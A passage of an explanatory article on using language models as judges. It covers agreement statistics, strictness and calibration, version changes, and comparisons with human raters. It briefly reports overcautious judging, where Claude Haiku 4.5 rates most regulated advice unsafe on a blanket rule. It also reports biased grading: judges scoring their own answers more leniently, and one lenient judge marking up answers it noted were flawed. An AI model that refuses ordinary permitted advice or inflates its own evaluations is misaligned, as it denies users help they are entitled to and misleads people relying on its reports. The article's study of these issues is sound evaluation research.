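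GPT-4o mini replied to every query. Six judges then answered six yes/no questions about each reply: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave enough warnings, and handled cultural details appropriately. The judges were GPT-4o mini itself, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also had the judges rate machine translations of the queries and replies into five other languages.

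The table gives the results in English. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges gave the same verdict, averaged over all pairs of judges.

| Criterion | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
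| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges gave the same safety verdict on regulated advice about 74% of the time, but that is no better than chance, because "safe" was such a common verdict. Suppose, for example, that five judges call all of 100 replies safe, and a sixth calls 75 of them unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges agree on every reply, and the five pairs that include the sixth judge each agree on 25, so raw agreement is 75%. But only 75 of the 600 verdicts are "unsafe", so assigning the verdicts at random would produce about 78% agreement, and alpha is about −0.14.

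The helpfulness scores show the same thing in the real data. Raw agreement was about 90% for both kinds of query, but alpha was 0.19 for regulated advice and 0.78 for violence. GPT-4o mini refused many of the violent requests, so the judges had many unhelpful replies to agree on.

Alpha can also mislead when one verdict is very rare. The judges disagreed about refusals in regulated advice in only about 10 of roughly 4,500 comparisons, but alpha was just 0.40. Refusals were so rare that one or two replies could change alpha substantially. An evaluator would need more of them to tell whether the judges can recognize refusals. For this reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

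Much of the disagreement about safety came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges called most of it safe. The prompt partly supports Haiku's verdicts, because it lists "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" among the things that can be unsafe. Haiku may have been the only judge to take that phrase literally. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked only some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand, so the study doesn't show which of the six judges were closest to what people think.

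The judges may have agreed more on violence partly because GPT-4o mini mostly answered these queries with refusals or standard safety disclaimers. The judges were often agreeing that a refusal is safe. They might have disagreed more about a frank but responsible answer to a question about extremism.

A single judge can also apply different standards of safety to the same reply in different languages. One query described the finances of a woman in Nairobi and asked for her likely credit score. GPT-4o mini replied with one sentence giving a range of 700 to 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English reply safe because it contained nothing harmful. It called the Hindi translation unsafe because a definite answer on a regulated subject, without an explanation or a disclaimer, could mislead. A human reviewer agreed with the verdict on the Hindi version.

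### Three examiners and a missing citation

The Thai bar examination study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues identifies a disagreement about the construct more precisely, because all its raters used the same official grading regulation. The examiners' dispute over one question arose from three of the 15 answers in the study.

In that question, a company dismisses its directors and registers the change, but the official gazette hasn't published it yet. Two of the former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. According to the examiners' model answer, the company has to pay. Section 1023 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code would normally let it argue that the former directors had no authority, but Section 1023/1 removes that defence against a seller who acted in good faith.

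The three candidates got this right, but the examiners found that they hadn't properly relied on Section 1023/1. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 2 to 5 if it is "somewhat acceptable", 5 to 6 if "acceptable", 7 to 8 if "good" and 9 to 10 if "very good". The regulation doesn't specify which band applies to an answer that lacks the decisive section.

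| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A considered the citation the point of the question and thought a candidate who left it out had given almost no usable reasoning. Examiner B accepted that the first candidate had reasoned along the right lines without naming the section, and examiner C also gave the answer a high mark.

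Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models mark the same three answers. Twenty-two models gave an average mark of at least 5, so the researchers grouped them with examiners B and C. These included large and small models from many companies. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 4.83. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came close to examiner A, and its marks were inconsistent.

"Sided with the majority" describes these models only loosely. By my count from the published averages, 16 of the 22 fell within examiner B and C's range of 6 to 8. But two of those 16, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, gave 5.5 to two of the three answers, well above examiner A's marks and below both B's and C's. GPT-5.4 Mini matched the majority's marks for a different reason, giving high marks because the conclusion was right even though its comments noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete.

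A middling average can also mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models in the middle, with an average of 4.83, but it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, effectively using the ten-point scale as pass or fail.

### Why a majority of models is not neutral

The agreement of 22 models and two examiners does not by itself show that examiner A is wrong. There is a reasonable argument against A, but it rests on the regulation and would be just as good if all 26 models had sided with A. Under the regulation, examiners must mark each issue in a question separately, and Section 1023/1 matters only to the first half of this question, which is worth five points. The first candidate also reached the right conclusion in the second half, and A's comment on that answer doesn't explain why it earned almost nothing.

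Agreement among several LLM judges is much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their judgments aren't independent. In Kohli's experiment, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

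A different kind of model might not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and finds that both types tend to make mistakes in the same places. Possible causes, which the data can't separate, include reading the rubric too literally, missing unwritten conventions, similar training, and reluctance to give top marks. The first two could also explain the models' answers about dehumanization, where people seem to have used a broader meaning than the question spelled out.

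The usual way of choosing a judge also favours the majority. If an evaluator picks the model that agrees best with a panel of three people, and two of them share a reading of the scale, a model with the minority reading will be rejected even if nobody has decided that reading is wrong.

Averaging the examiners' marks causes a different problem. The three averages are 5.3, 5 and 4.8, although no examiner gave any of these answers a mark between 2 and 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks are closer overall to these averages than any examiner's, so it would look like the best of the six raters because its marks are close to a compromise that no examiner proposed.

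The evidence for a real minority reading is weak, since it comes from one examiner and three answers. The raters may also have disagreed about what the second answer contained. Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini cited its absence as a reason for a lower grade. At least part of their disagreement may come from a misreading, which a clearer regulation wouldn't fix.

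### Strictness or a different construct?

A rater who is merely stricter than the others should mark every answer lower by about the same amount. On the 12 undisputed answers, examiner A averaged 5.5, against 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C, a gap of between half a point and a point. On the three disputed answers, the gap was more than five points. Adding five points to all of A's marks would bring the disputed answers into line but make A far too generous on the others. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as good legal reasoning.

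The models' general readiness to flag hateful comments is mainly a matter of strictness, like the differences in severity that Sunkavalli found among essay-scoring judges. An evaluator could correct for it by shifting a judge's position on the scale. The same shift wouldn't correct the answers about dehumanization and genocide, because the models said yes to those questions less often than their overall severity predicted, and to the "hate speech" question more often. Making the models less ready to flag comments in general would make them even less likely to call a comment dehumanizing when people do.

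Haiku's verdicts on regulated advice are harder to classify. If nearly every other judge calls nearly every reply safe, a very low tolerance for risk and a rule against giving such advice predict the same verdicts. Haiku's explanations suggest a rule, and so does its consistency when the researchers paraphrased the replies (its safety verdicts had an alpha of 0.65, the highest of the six judges). This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's explanation may not be what caused its verdict. A better test would include risky replies in unregulated fields, which a judge with a low tolerance for risk would flag, and harmless advice in regulated fields, which a judge with a rule would flag.

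High agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they share a scale with people, because judges can share an understanding of the construct that people don't. The clearest example is the question that asks directly whether a comment is hate speech. On this question, the nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study had an alpha of 0.861, their second highest on the ten questions, while people had an alpha of only 0.662. But the models' average agreement with the median human response was the lowest of the ten, with a weighted kappa of 0.70.

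## What do differences in strictness do to pass marks, trends and rankings?

A strict judge can rank essays in the same order as a lenient one and still fail most of a class that the lenient judge would have passed. Sunkavalli measured effects like these in the August 2026 audit of essay-scoring judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data, and two of the hypotheses turned out to be wrong.

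### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Most of the results come from 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Its rubric has five competencies, each worth up to 200 points in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from the public ASAP collection. Two trained people had marked each of them. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every Portuguese essay three times. Only eleven scored the English essays, because Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

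On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average.

The human ENEM scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about who marked them. It is uncertain, then, how strict any judge is compared with a proper examiner, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores. The English essays give a better idea of how much people differ. The two trained markers' averages differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges have more chances to differ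 than two people, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allows for this, and the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

A judge's strictness also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to strict (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' scores by roughly 140 points. A correction worked out for one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

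The judges were also stricter with good essays than with bad ones. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The judges seem to use a narrower range of scores, though some of the difference is a statistical artefact. The essays with the highest human scores include some that happened to get a generous marker, so even a perfect judge would tend to score this group lower.

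To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained marker's scores and compared the judges with the other marker. All eleven judges still compressed the range on two of the four essay sets. They did not compress it on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. So judges do compress the range on some tasks, but the ENEM figures probably exaggerate how much.

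### Essays that wrongly fail

Suppose the pass mark for the ENEM essays is 600. Amazon's Nova Lite, which averaged 148 points below the human scores, would wrongly fail 56% of all the essays and wrongly pass 1%. On one of the English sets, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays, with a median of 66%. A trained human marker wrongly failed 4%.

One remedy is to have people mark some of the essays, work out how far the judge's average is from theirs, and add the difference to all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 human-marked essays and tested the result on 400 others, over 200 random splits of the data, though this trial wasn't part of the pre-registered plan. Nova Lite's wrongful fails fell from 56% to 10%, but its wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so it was wrong about 26% of the essays instead of 57%. Even the corrected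 scores are a poor way to decide who passes, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted.

Most of the benefit of calibration came from the first ten human-marked essays. Averaged over the judges, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points without calibration, 167 with ten marked essays and 160 with a hundred. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154, though the difference was too small to be sure of, and Nova Lite's figures stayed at 10% and 16%. A more flexible method, matching the whole distribution of the judge's scores to the human one, did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the sample.

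Calibration can't do much more, because a judge's mean squared error is the square of its average offset plus the variance of the remaining error. Nova Lite's typical error was 216 points and its offset was 148, so even a perfect correction for average strictness would leave a typical error of about 157 points (216² − 148² ≈ 157²). Some of this must be error in the human scores, since each essay has only one set. The rest comes from essays that the judge and the human marker rate differently for reasons other than strictness.

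### Why scoring an essay again doesn't help much

Sunkavalli's data show that averaging repeated runs can achieve little. When the same judge scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The judges' individual reactions to particular essays, which stayed the same from run to run, had a standard deviation of about 59 points. Averaging nine runs would reduce the 43 points to 14, but would not reduce the 59 points or Nova Lite's offset of 148.

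The judges were already consistent enough, since nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run and the other three needed two. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variation between runs came from the randomness setting that Sunkavalli had chosen, so it was avoidable. Turning that randomness off changed the judges' average strictness by at most 9 points.

The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained markers on only one of the four sets of English essays.

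### When a new version replaces the judge

A constant offset doesn't distort a comparison over time if the same judge scores everything. But developers keep replacing their models, and Sunkavalli found that all five replacements in the study changed the average ENEM score by more than chance could explain.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
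| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school system had switched its essay marking from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 from one year to the next, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if they wrote just as well. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, but the correction for a single school system could easily be off by up to 13 points.

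Detecting that a judge has changed is easier than correcting for the change. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. The judge's measured agreement with people also clearly changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted one of Sunkavalli's hypotheses, that a new version could shift the scores without affecting agreement, which would make the shift hard to notice.

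All these models ran on one company's servers, so some of the shifts could have come from changes in the software around the model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by downloading three pairs of models and having them score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so newer judges are evidently not always stricter. In a separate test through OpenAI's servers, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4.

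Some of the changes weren't shifts in strictness. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its scores reflected almost none of this. The same model didn't have this problem with code reviews.

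If a funder had used these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals, replacing the old version with the new one would have changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some turnover happens even when the same version scores everything twice, but changing versions added 12 to 35 percentage points. Calibration can't undo these changes because it keeps the new judge's ranking. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend calibrating only if the average score is all that has changed. If the ranking has changed, they recommend rescoring the old items or keeping the old judge. They advise against using a judge that has stopped distinguishing between items.

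A larger judge is not necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and found a robust improvement only between 1.7 billion and 4 billion.

### Which claims survive?

Sunkavalli's other failed hypothesis was that removing the judges' offsets would change how they ranked against each other. Evaluators often choose the judge with the highest weighted kappa against human scores, and a strict judge can do badly on this measure because of its offset alone. Removing the offsets reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 of kappa. Randomly shuffled corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107, so none of the real reversals counted as evidence of an effect.

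That result is reassuring only up to a point. The test couldn't have detected a reversal much smaller than 0.11, and the twelve judges' kappas ran only from 0.18 to 0.38, so there was room for a good deal of undetected reordering. It also says nothing about how strictness affects rankings of essays or AI systems. (Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement, as in Guerdan and colleagues' experiment, can go wrong for reasons unrelated to strictness.)

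Suppose four judges score student essays A and B from 2025 and C and D from 2026, and the pass mark is 600. The first judge gives the correct scores. The second gives every essay 100 points less, the third halves every score's distance from 500, and the fourth has a different idea of good writing.

| | Correct | 100 points stricter | Compressed range | Different construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A and B (2025) | 540, 660 | 440, 560 | 520, 580 | 680, 610 |
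| Scores for C and D (2026) | 620, 720 | 520, 620 | 560, 610 | 560, 640 |
| Order, best first | D, B, C, A | D, B, C, A | D, B, C, A | A, D, B, C |
| Average gap, 2026 minus 2025 | +70 | +70 | +35 | −45 |
| Share above the cut-off | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75%, but A passes instead of C |
| Trend, if this judge replaces the correct one in 2026 | +70 | −30 | −15 | 0 |

The strict judge preserves the order and the average gap, while the judge with the compressed range preserves the order and only the direction of the gap. Both give the wrong pass rate, and either would make a real improvement look like a decline if it took over the scoring halfway through. The fourth judge measures a different construct, so none of these results can be relied on. Its pass rate is correct only by chance, and it passes the wrong essays.

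Even the order stays the same only if one judge scores all the essays. If the strict judge scored B and the correct judge scored the others, B would drop from second place to third. On a scale with few levels, compression can also erase the order of nearby items by giving them the same score, as in the extreme case of Mistral Small 3.2.

### Regrading AI evaluations

Developers of AI systems face the same problems when they publish a score that depends on one judge. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) introduced a test of whether models treat opposing political views equally. Each of the test's 1,350 prompt pairs asks for help with both sides of an issue, such as a persuasive essay for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet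 4.5 itself on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 92% of the verdicts about even-handedness, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar comparison. But most answers were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical documentation for the test, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, which implies that chance would have produced about 82% agreement. The two graders' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.86.

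Llama 4, which had done worst, had the largest change in score. When Anthropic's staff read the answers, they found that the graders had measured even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by observing that the issue is complex, or when both answers were helpful but one was much better argued. Claude rated both kinds of pair as uneven. This looks like a difference in the construct being measured.

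The graders did differ in strictness on another measure, how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Anthropic normally counted Claude's grade as a yes if Claude gave "yes" a probability of at least 50%, but lowered the threshold to 10% here to match GPT-5. This is a sensible calibration, but the agreement Anthropic reports on this measure was calculated after the adjustment.

None of this undermines the main result, because Anthropic had already described the top four models as performing similarly. It would matter more for a comparison over time. Anthropic runs the test before each launch and has since reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These can be meaningfully compared with the 2025 scores only if the same grader produced both.

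*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a later study that reused the rubric, found a much larger effect. Eleven models argued for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and judges from three companies rated the same 2,419 pairs of texts. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed, so Gemini found uneven treatment about five times as often. If a developer required a score of 90%, the result would pass with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge but fail with Gemini.

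With all three judges, however, uneven pairs were concentrated in the same topics, chiefly gender, immigration and climate change, and favoured the same side. When the researchers checked 12 disagreements between Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini by hand, they thought Gemini had followed the rubric in 11. In some of these, the model being evaluated had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have accepted such answers because they were long.

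The third judge, Cohere's Command A, had a more basic problem with a separate scale for refusals, which runs from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (an unhelpful refusal). All three judges had the same written definitions of the five levels, but Command A's ratings correlated negatively with those of both other judges, at −0.35 and −0.49. Amayuelas and colleagues concluded that it had applied the scale in reverse.

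Strictness has a more direct effect when a benchmark has a pass mark. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios about topics such as honesty, manipulation and accepting human oversight. A response passes if the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gives it at least 4 out of 5. On about 450 transcripts that three judges scored, Opus averaged 4.06, Gemini 3 Pro 4.15 and GPT-5.2 3.43. The 0.63 gap between Opus and GPT-5.2 is larger than the gap between the 6th and 18th models on the leaderboard. If GPT-5.2 replaced Opus and were equally strict with every model, the leaderboard's order would stay the same, but many responses that now pass would fail.

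Petrova and Burden also had people rate 50 transcripts, and the average rating was 3.67. They had deliberately chosen many borderline cases for this check, so the average doesn't show that Opus is too lenient. They found no sign that Opus favoured its own family. It scored Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored them higher too, by 0.39 and 0.35 points.

Changing the judge sometimes shifts every model's score by a similar amount. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of small models that write long stories, regraded five models on a writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5. Every model's quality score fell by 15 to 21 points, but the ranking stayed the same and the gaps between models stayed roughly the same. The choice of judge may hardly matter when a task has a definite answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed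 on 99.6% of verdicts across 22 cybersecurity tasks, and no model's score moved by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

Differences in strictness do the most damage when they depend on which system the judge is rating. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests from scientists, used three judges, two of which were also competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three, but it was 0.83 points more lenient with its own answers, after allowing for the scores the other judges gave them. That is about twice the gap between first and second place. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that process images and text graded one another. Every model favoured itself, and the weakest gained the most, at 12.9 points.

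## How can a judge be compared with people who disagree?

LLM judges can appear to do better than people on the items that people dispute most. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this when they grouped items by how much the human raters agreed. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people label whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

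| People who agreed | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset the judge seems to do slightly better than people, but its lead comes from the disputed items, where even random labels can produce one. If two people give an item different labels, a third label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, because it either matches one of them or matches neither. In simulations by Elangovan and colleagues, random labels could look better than human ones when enough items were disputed.

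The unanimous items skew the comparison in the other direction by overstating how much people agree. People have an alpha of 1 on these items only because the researchers selected the ones on which all five raters agreed, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. A fair comparison needs a person whose ratings, like the judge's, were not used to select the items.

### Why a median is an easy target

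*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for judges of software. The comparison starts with the judge's agreement with the usual gold label, which here is the median of each item's pooled human ratings. The raw gap is the difference between that agreement and people's agreement with one another.

Suppose six people rate an item 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates it 3. The median human rating is 2.

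| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 1.73 |
| The judge and the median of all six | 1.00 |
| One person and the median of the other five | 1.00 |
| The judge and one person | 1.33 |

The raw gap compares the first two rows and makes the judge look much better than people. But it measures the judge's distance from the middle of the panel, and each person's distance from every other person, including the ones who gave a 0 and a 4. For the matched gap, He and colleagues give people the same kind of target by comparing each rater with the median of the others, as in the third row, and the judge's lead disappears.

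They also try the judge as an extra rater, with no pooling, which means comparing the last row with the first. The judge still looks better here, for much the same reason as the random labels did. An item counts as disputed only if its raters are far apart, but the judge is free to coincide with one of them. (The real analysis uses alpha over a whole group of items instead of distances on one.)

Two controls deal with this selection effect. In the first, three of six raters determine which items are contested, and the other three supply the ratings for the comparison. The researchers average the result over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. In the second, one rater takes the judge's place, and the remaining raters determine which items are contested and provide the baseline. If this rater also seems to beat the other raters on contested items, a model's lead on those items isn't evidence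 of skill.

Published validations sometimes compare different kinds of agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge's agreement with the combined labels of five experts (a kappa of 0.77 on one criterion) to the agreement between pairs of experts (0.62 to 0.88). It also reported the judge's agreement with each expert separately, which allows a fairer comparison. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used individual raters throughout, with a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.76 between two people.

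### Three software benchmarks

He and colleagues reanalysed three benchmarks, using the judge that had done best in each original study. The first has short summaries of code. The second has commit messages, which are programmers' notes on changes to a program, rated for how well they describe what changed and why. The third has snippets of Java code, which computer science students rated for readability.

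| Benchmark | Items | Ratings per item | What counts as most contested | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | All three ratings differ | 3–12% |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | Ratings span two points or more | 45% (what), 50% (why) |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Fewer than three raters gave the median | 7% |

The shares aren't comparable across benchmarks, because six ratings are much more likely to span two points than three ratings are to all differ. The rule for summaries also doesn't account for the size of a disagreement, so ratings of 2, 3 and 4 count as more contested than 1, 1 and 5. Still, for every criterion, people didn't fully agree on over a third of the items, even with the looser definition of agreement used for readability.

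Over all items, every original judge scored below the held-out human, though sometimes only slightly. On how well commit messages explain why a change was made, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label, against 0.78 for a person. On readability, Mistral Large scored 0.28, against 0.40 for people under the matched baseline. With only 124 snippets, that difference wasn't statistically significant. Before matching, the human figure was 0.23, so the model had seemed to do better than people.

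On the contested half of the "why" ratings, GPT-4's alpha with the panel was 0.63, while people's alpha with one another was 0.40. A held-out person scored 0.57 against the rest of the panel, so most of GPT-4's lead came from being compared with a panel, which is easier to agree with than individual people. The remaining lead of 0.06 was not significant, and it fell to 0.03 when separate raters chose the items. GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when treated as an extra rater, but that comparison doesn't correct for how the items were selected.

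On the code summaries whose coverage of the code was most contested, GPT-4-turbo was 0.43 ahead of people in both Java and Python. In the matched baseline, a held-out person played the judge and was ahead by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. Each summary had only three ratings, so that person was compared with the median of the other two, which smooths out very little. Against the same two raters on the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo was still ahead, but by only 0.26 and 0.30, so despite its apparent advantage over people, it did worse than an ordinary rater in the same position.

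LLM judges also do worse than people on clear items under the fairer comparison. When He and colleagues repeated the commit-message analysis without using the held-out rater's scores to choose the items, people's alpha on the unanimous messages fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4's was still significantly lower.

### Do newer judges do better?

He et al. then tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several judgements. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies to one model and merges the results. Both methods ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to save money. The table gives alpha between each judge and the pooled label, calculated over all items.

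| | Commit messages: what | Commit messages: why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Best original judge | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

The newer models were better than GPT-4 at rating a message's description of what had changed, but worse at rating its explanation of why. No newer judge beat the original one in more than four of the nine comparisons, which include those on code summaries. The multi-agent methods did well on readability but badly on explanations. CodeVisionary's lead over a person on readability became significant in one of the checks.

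These results don't show that the newer models are worse at understanding code. Alpha counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, so a model could score badly just for being stricter or more lenient than the panel. He and colleagues also reused the original studies' prompts word for word, so the newer models had no chance to adjust to each panel's use of the scale.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

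For evaluators who need a single score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). HCA is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a judge that is as close to people as people are to one another. The random scorer ignores the item and gives each rating as often as people give it across the benchmark.

HCA uses three average distances for each item: *C* between pairs of people, *D* between the judge and people, and *R* between the random scorer and people. The item's weight, *w*, is *R* − *C*, or zero if that is negative. Then

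HCA = sum of *w*(*R* − *D*) / sum of *w*(*R* − *C*)

He and colleagues give an example with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where all five ratings are equally common.

| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight | Judge's rating | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Irrelevant |

The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67 and the bottom is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so HCA is 0.60. This puts the judge 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

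On the second item, the judge is closer to people than people are to one another, because it gave the most popular rating. A judge that does this consistently can score above 1, but He and colleagues say this need not mean that it is more accurate. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, and even the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.01. The random and human levels are close together on that benchmark, so the scores separate judges poorly. On the summaries and commit messages, the highest score was 0.91, by QwQ-32B on "why".

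The third item does not affect the result, even if the judge agrees completely with the person who gave it a 1 or the one who gave it a 5. Leaving it out is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but if the raters understand the construct differently, HCA omits the items that would show which understanding the judge's scores reflect. He and colleagues recommend reporting HCA alongside results for each level of agreement, and keeping people to review contested items.

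### The alternative annotator test

An evaluator may want to know only whether a judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for deciding this that needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. They hold out one rater and check, for each item, whether the judge's or that rater's answer is closer to those of the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.

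Suppose the judge is closer to the other raters' scores on 12 of 100 items, the rater being compared is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. The judge is then at least as good on 82% of items and the rater on 88%, so the judge falls short by six percentage points. Because judges cost less than human raters, the rule allows them some shortfall. Calderon and colleagues suggest allowing 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against skilled raters and 10 against crowdworkers. The judge beats a rater if its shortfall is significantly smaller than this allowance. Six points is small enough against an expert here, but not against a crowdworker. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

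A pass therefore supports only the claim that using the judge is a reasonable alternative to hiring another rater like these, not that the judge is as accurate as they are. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

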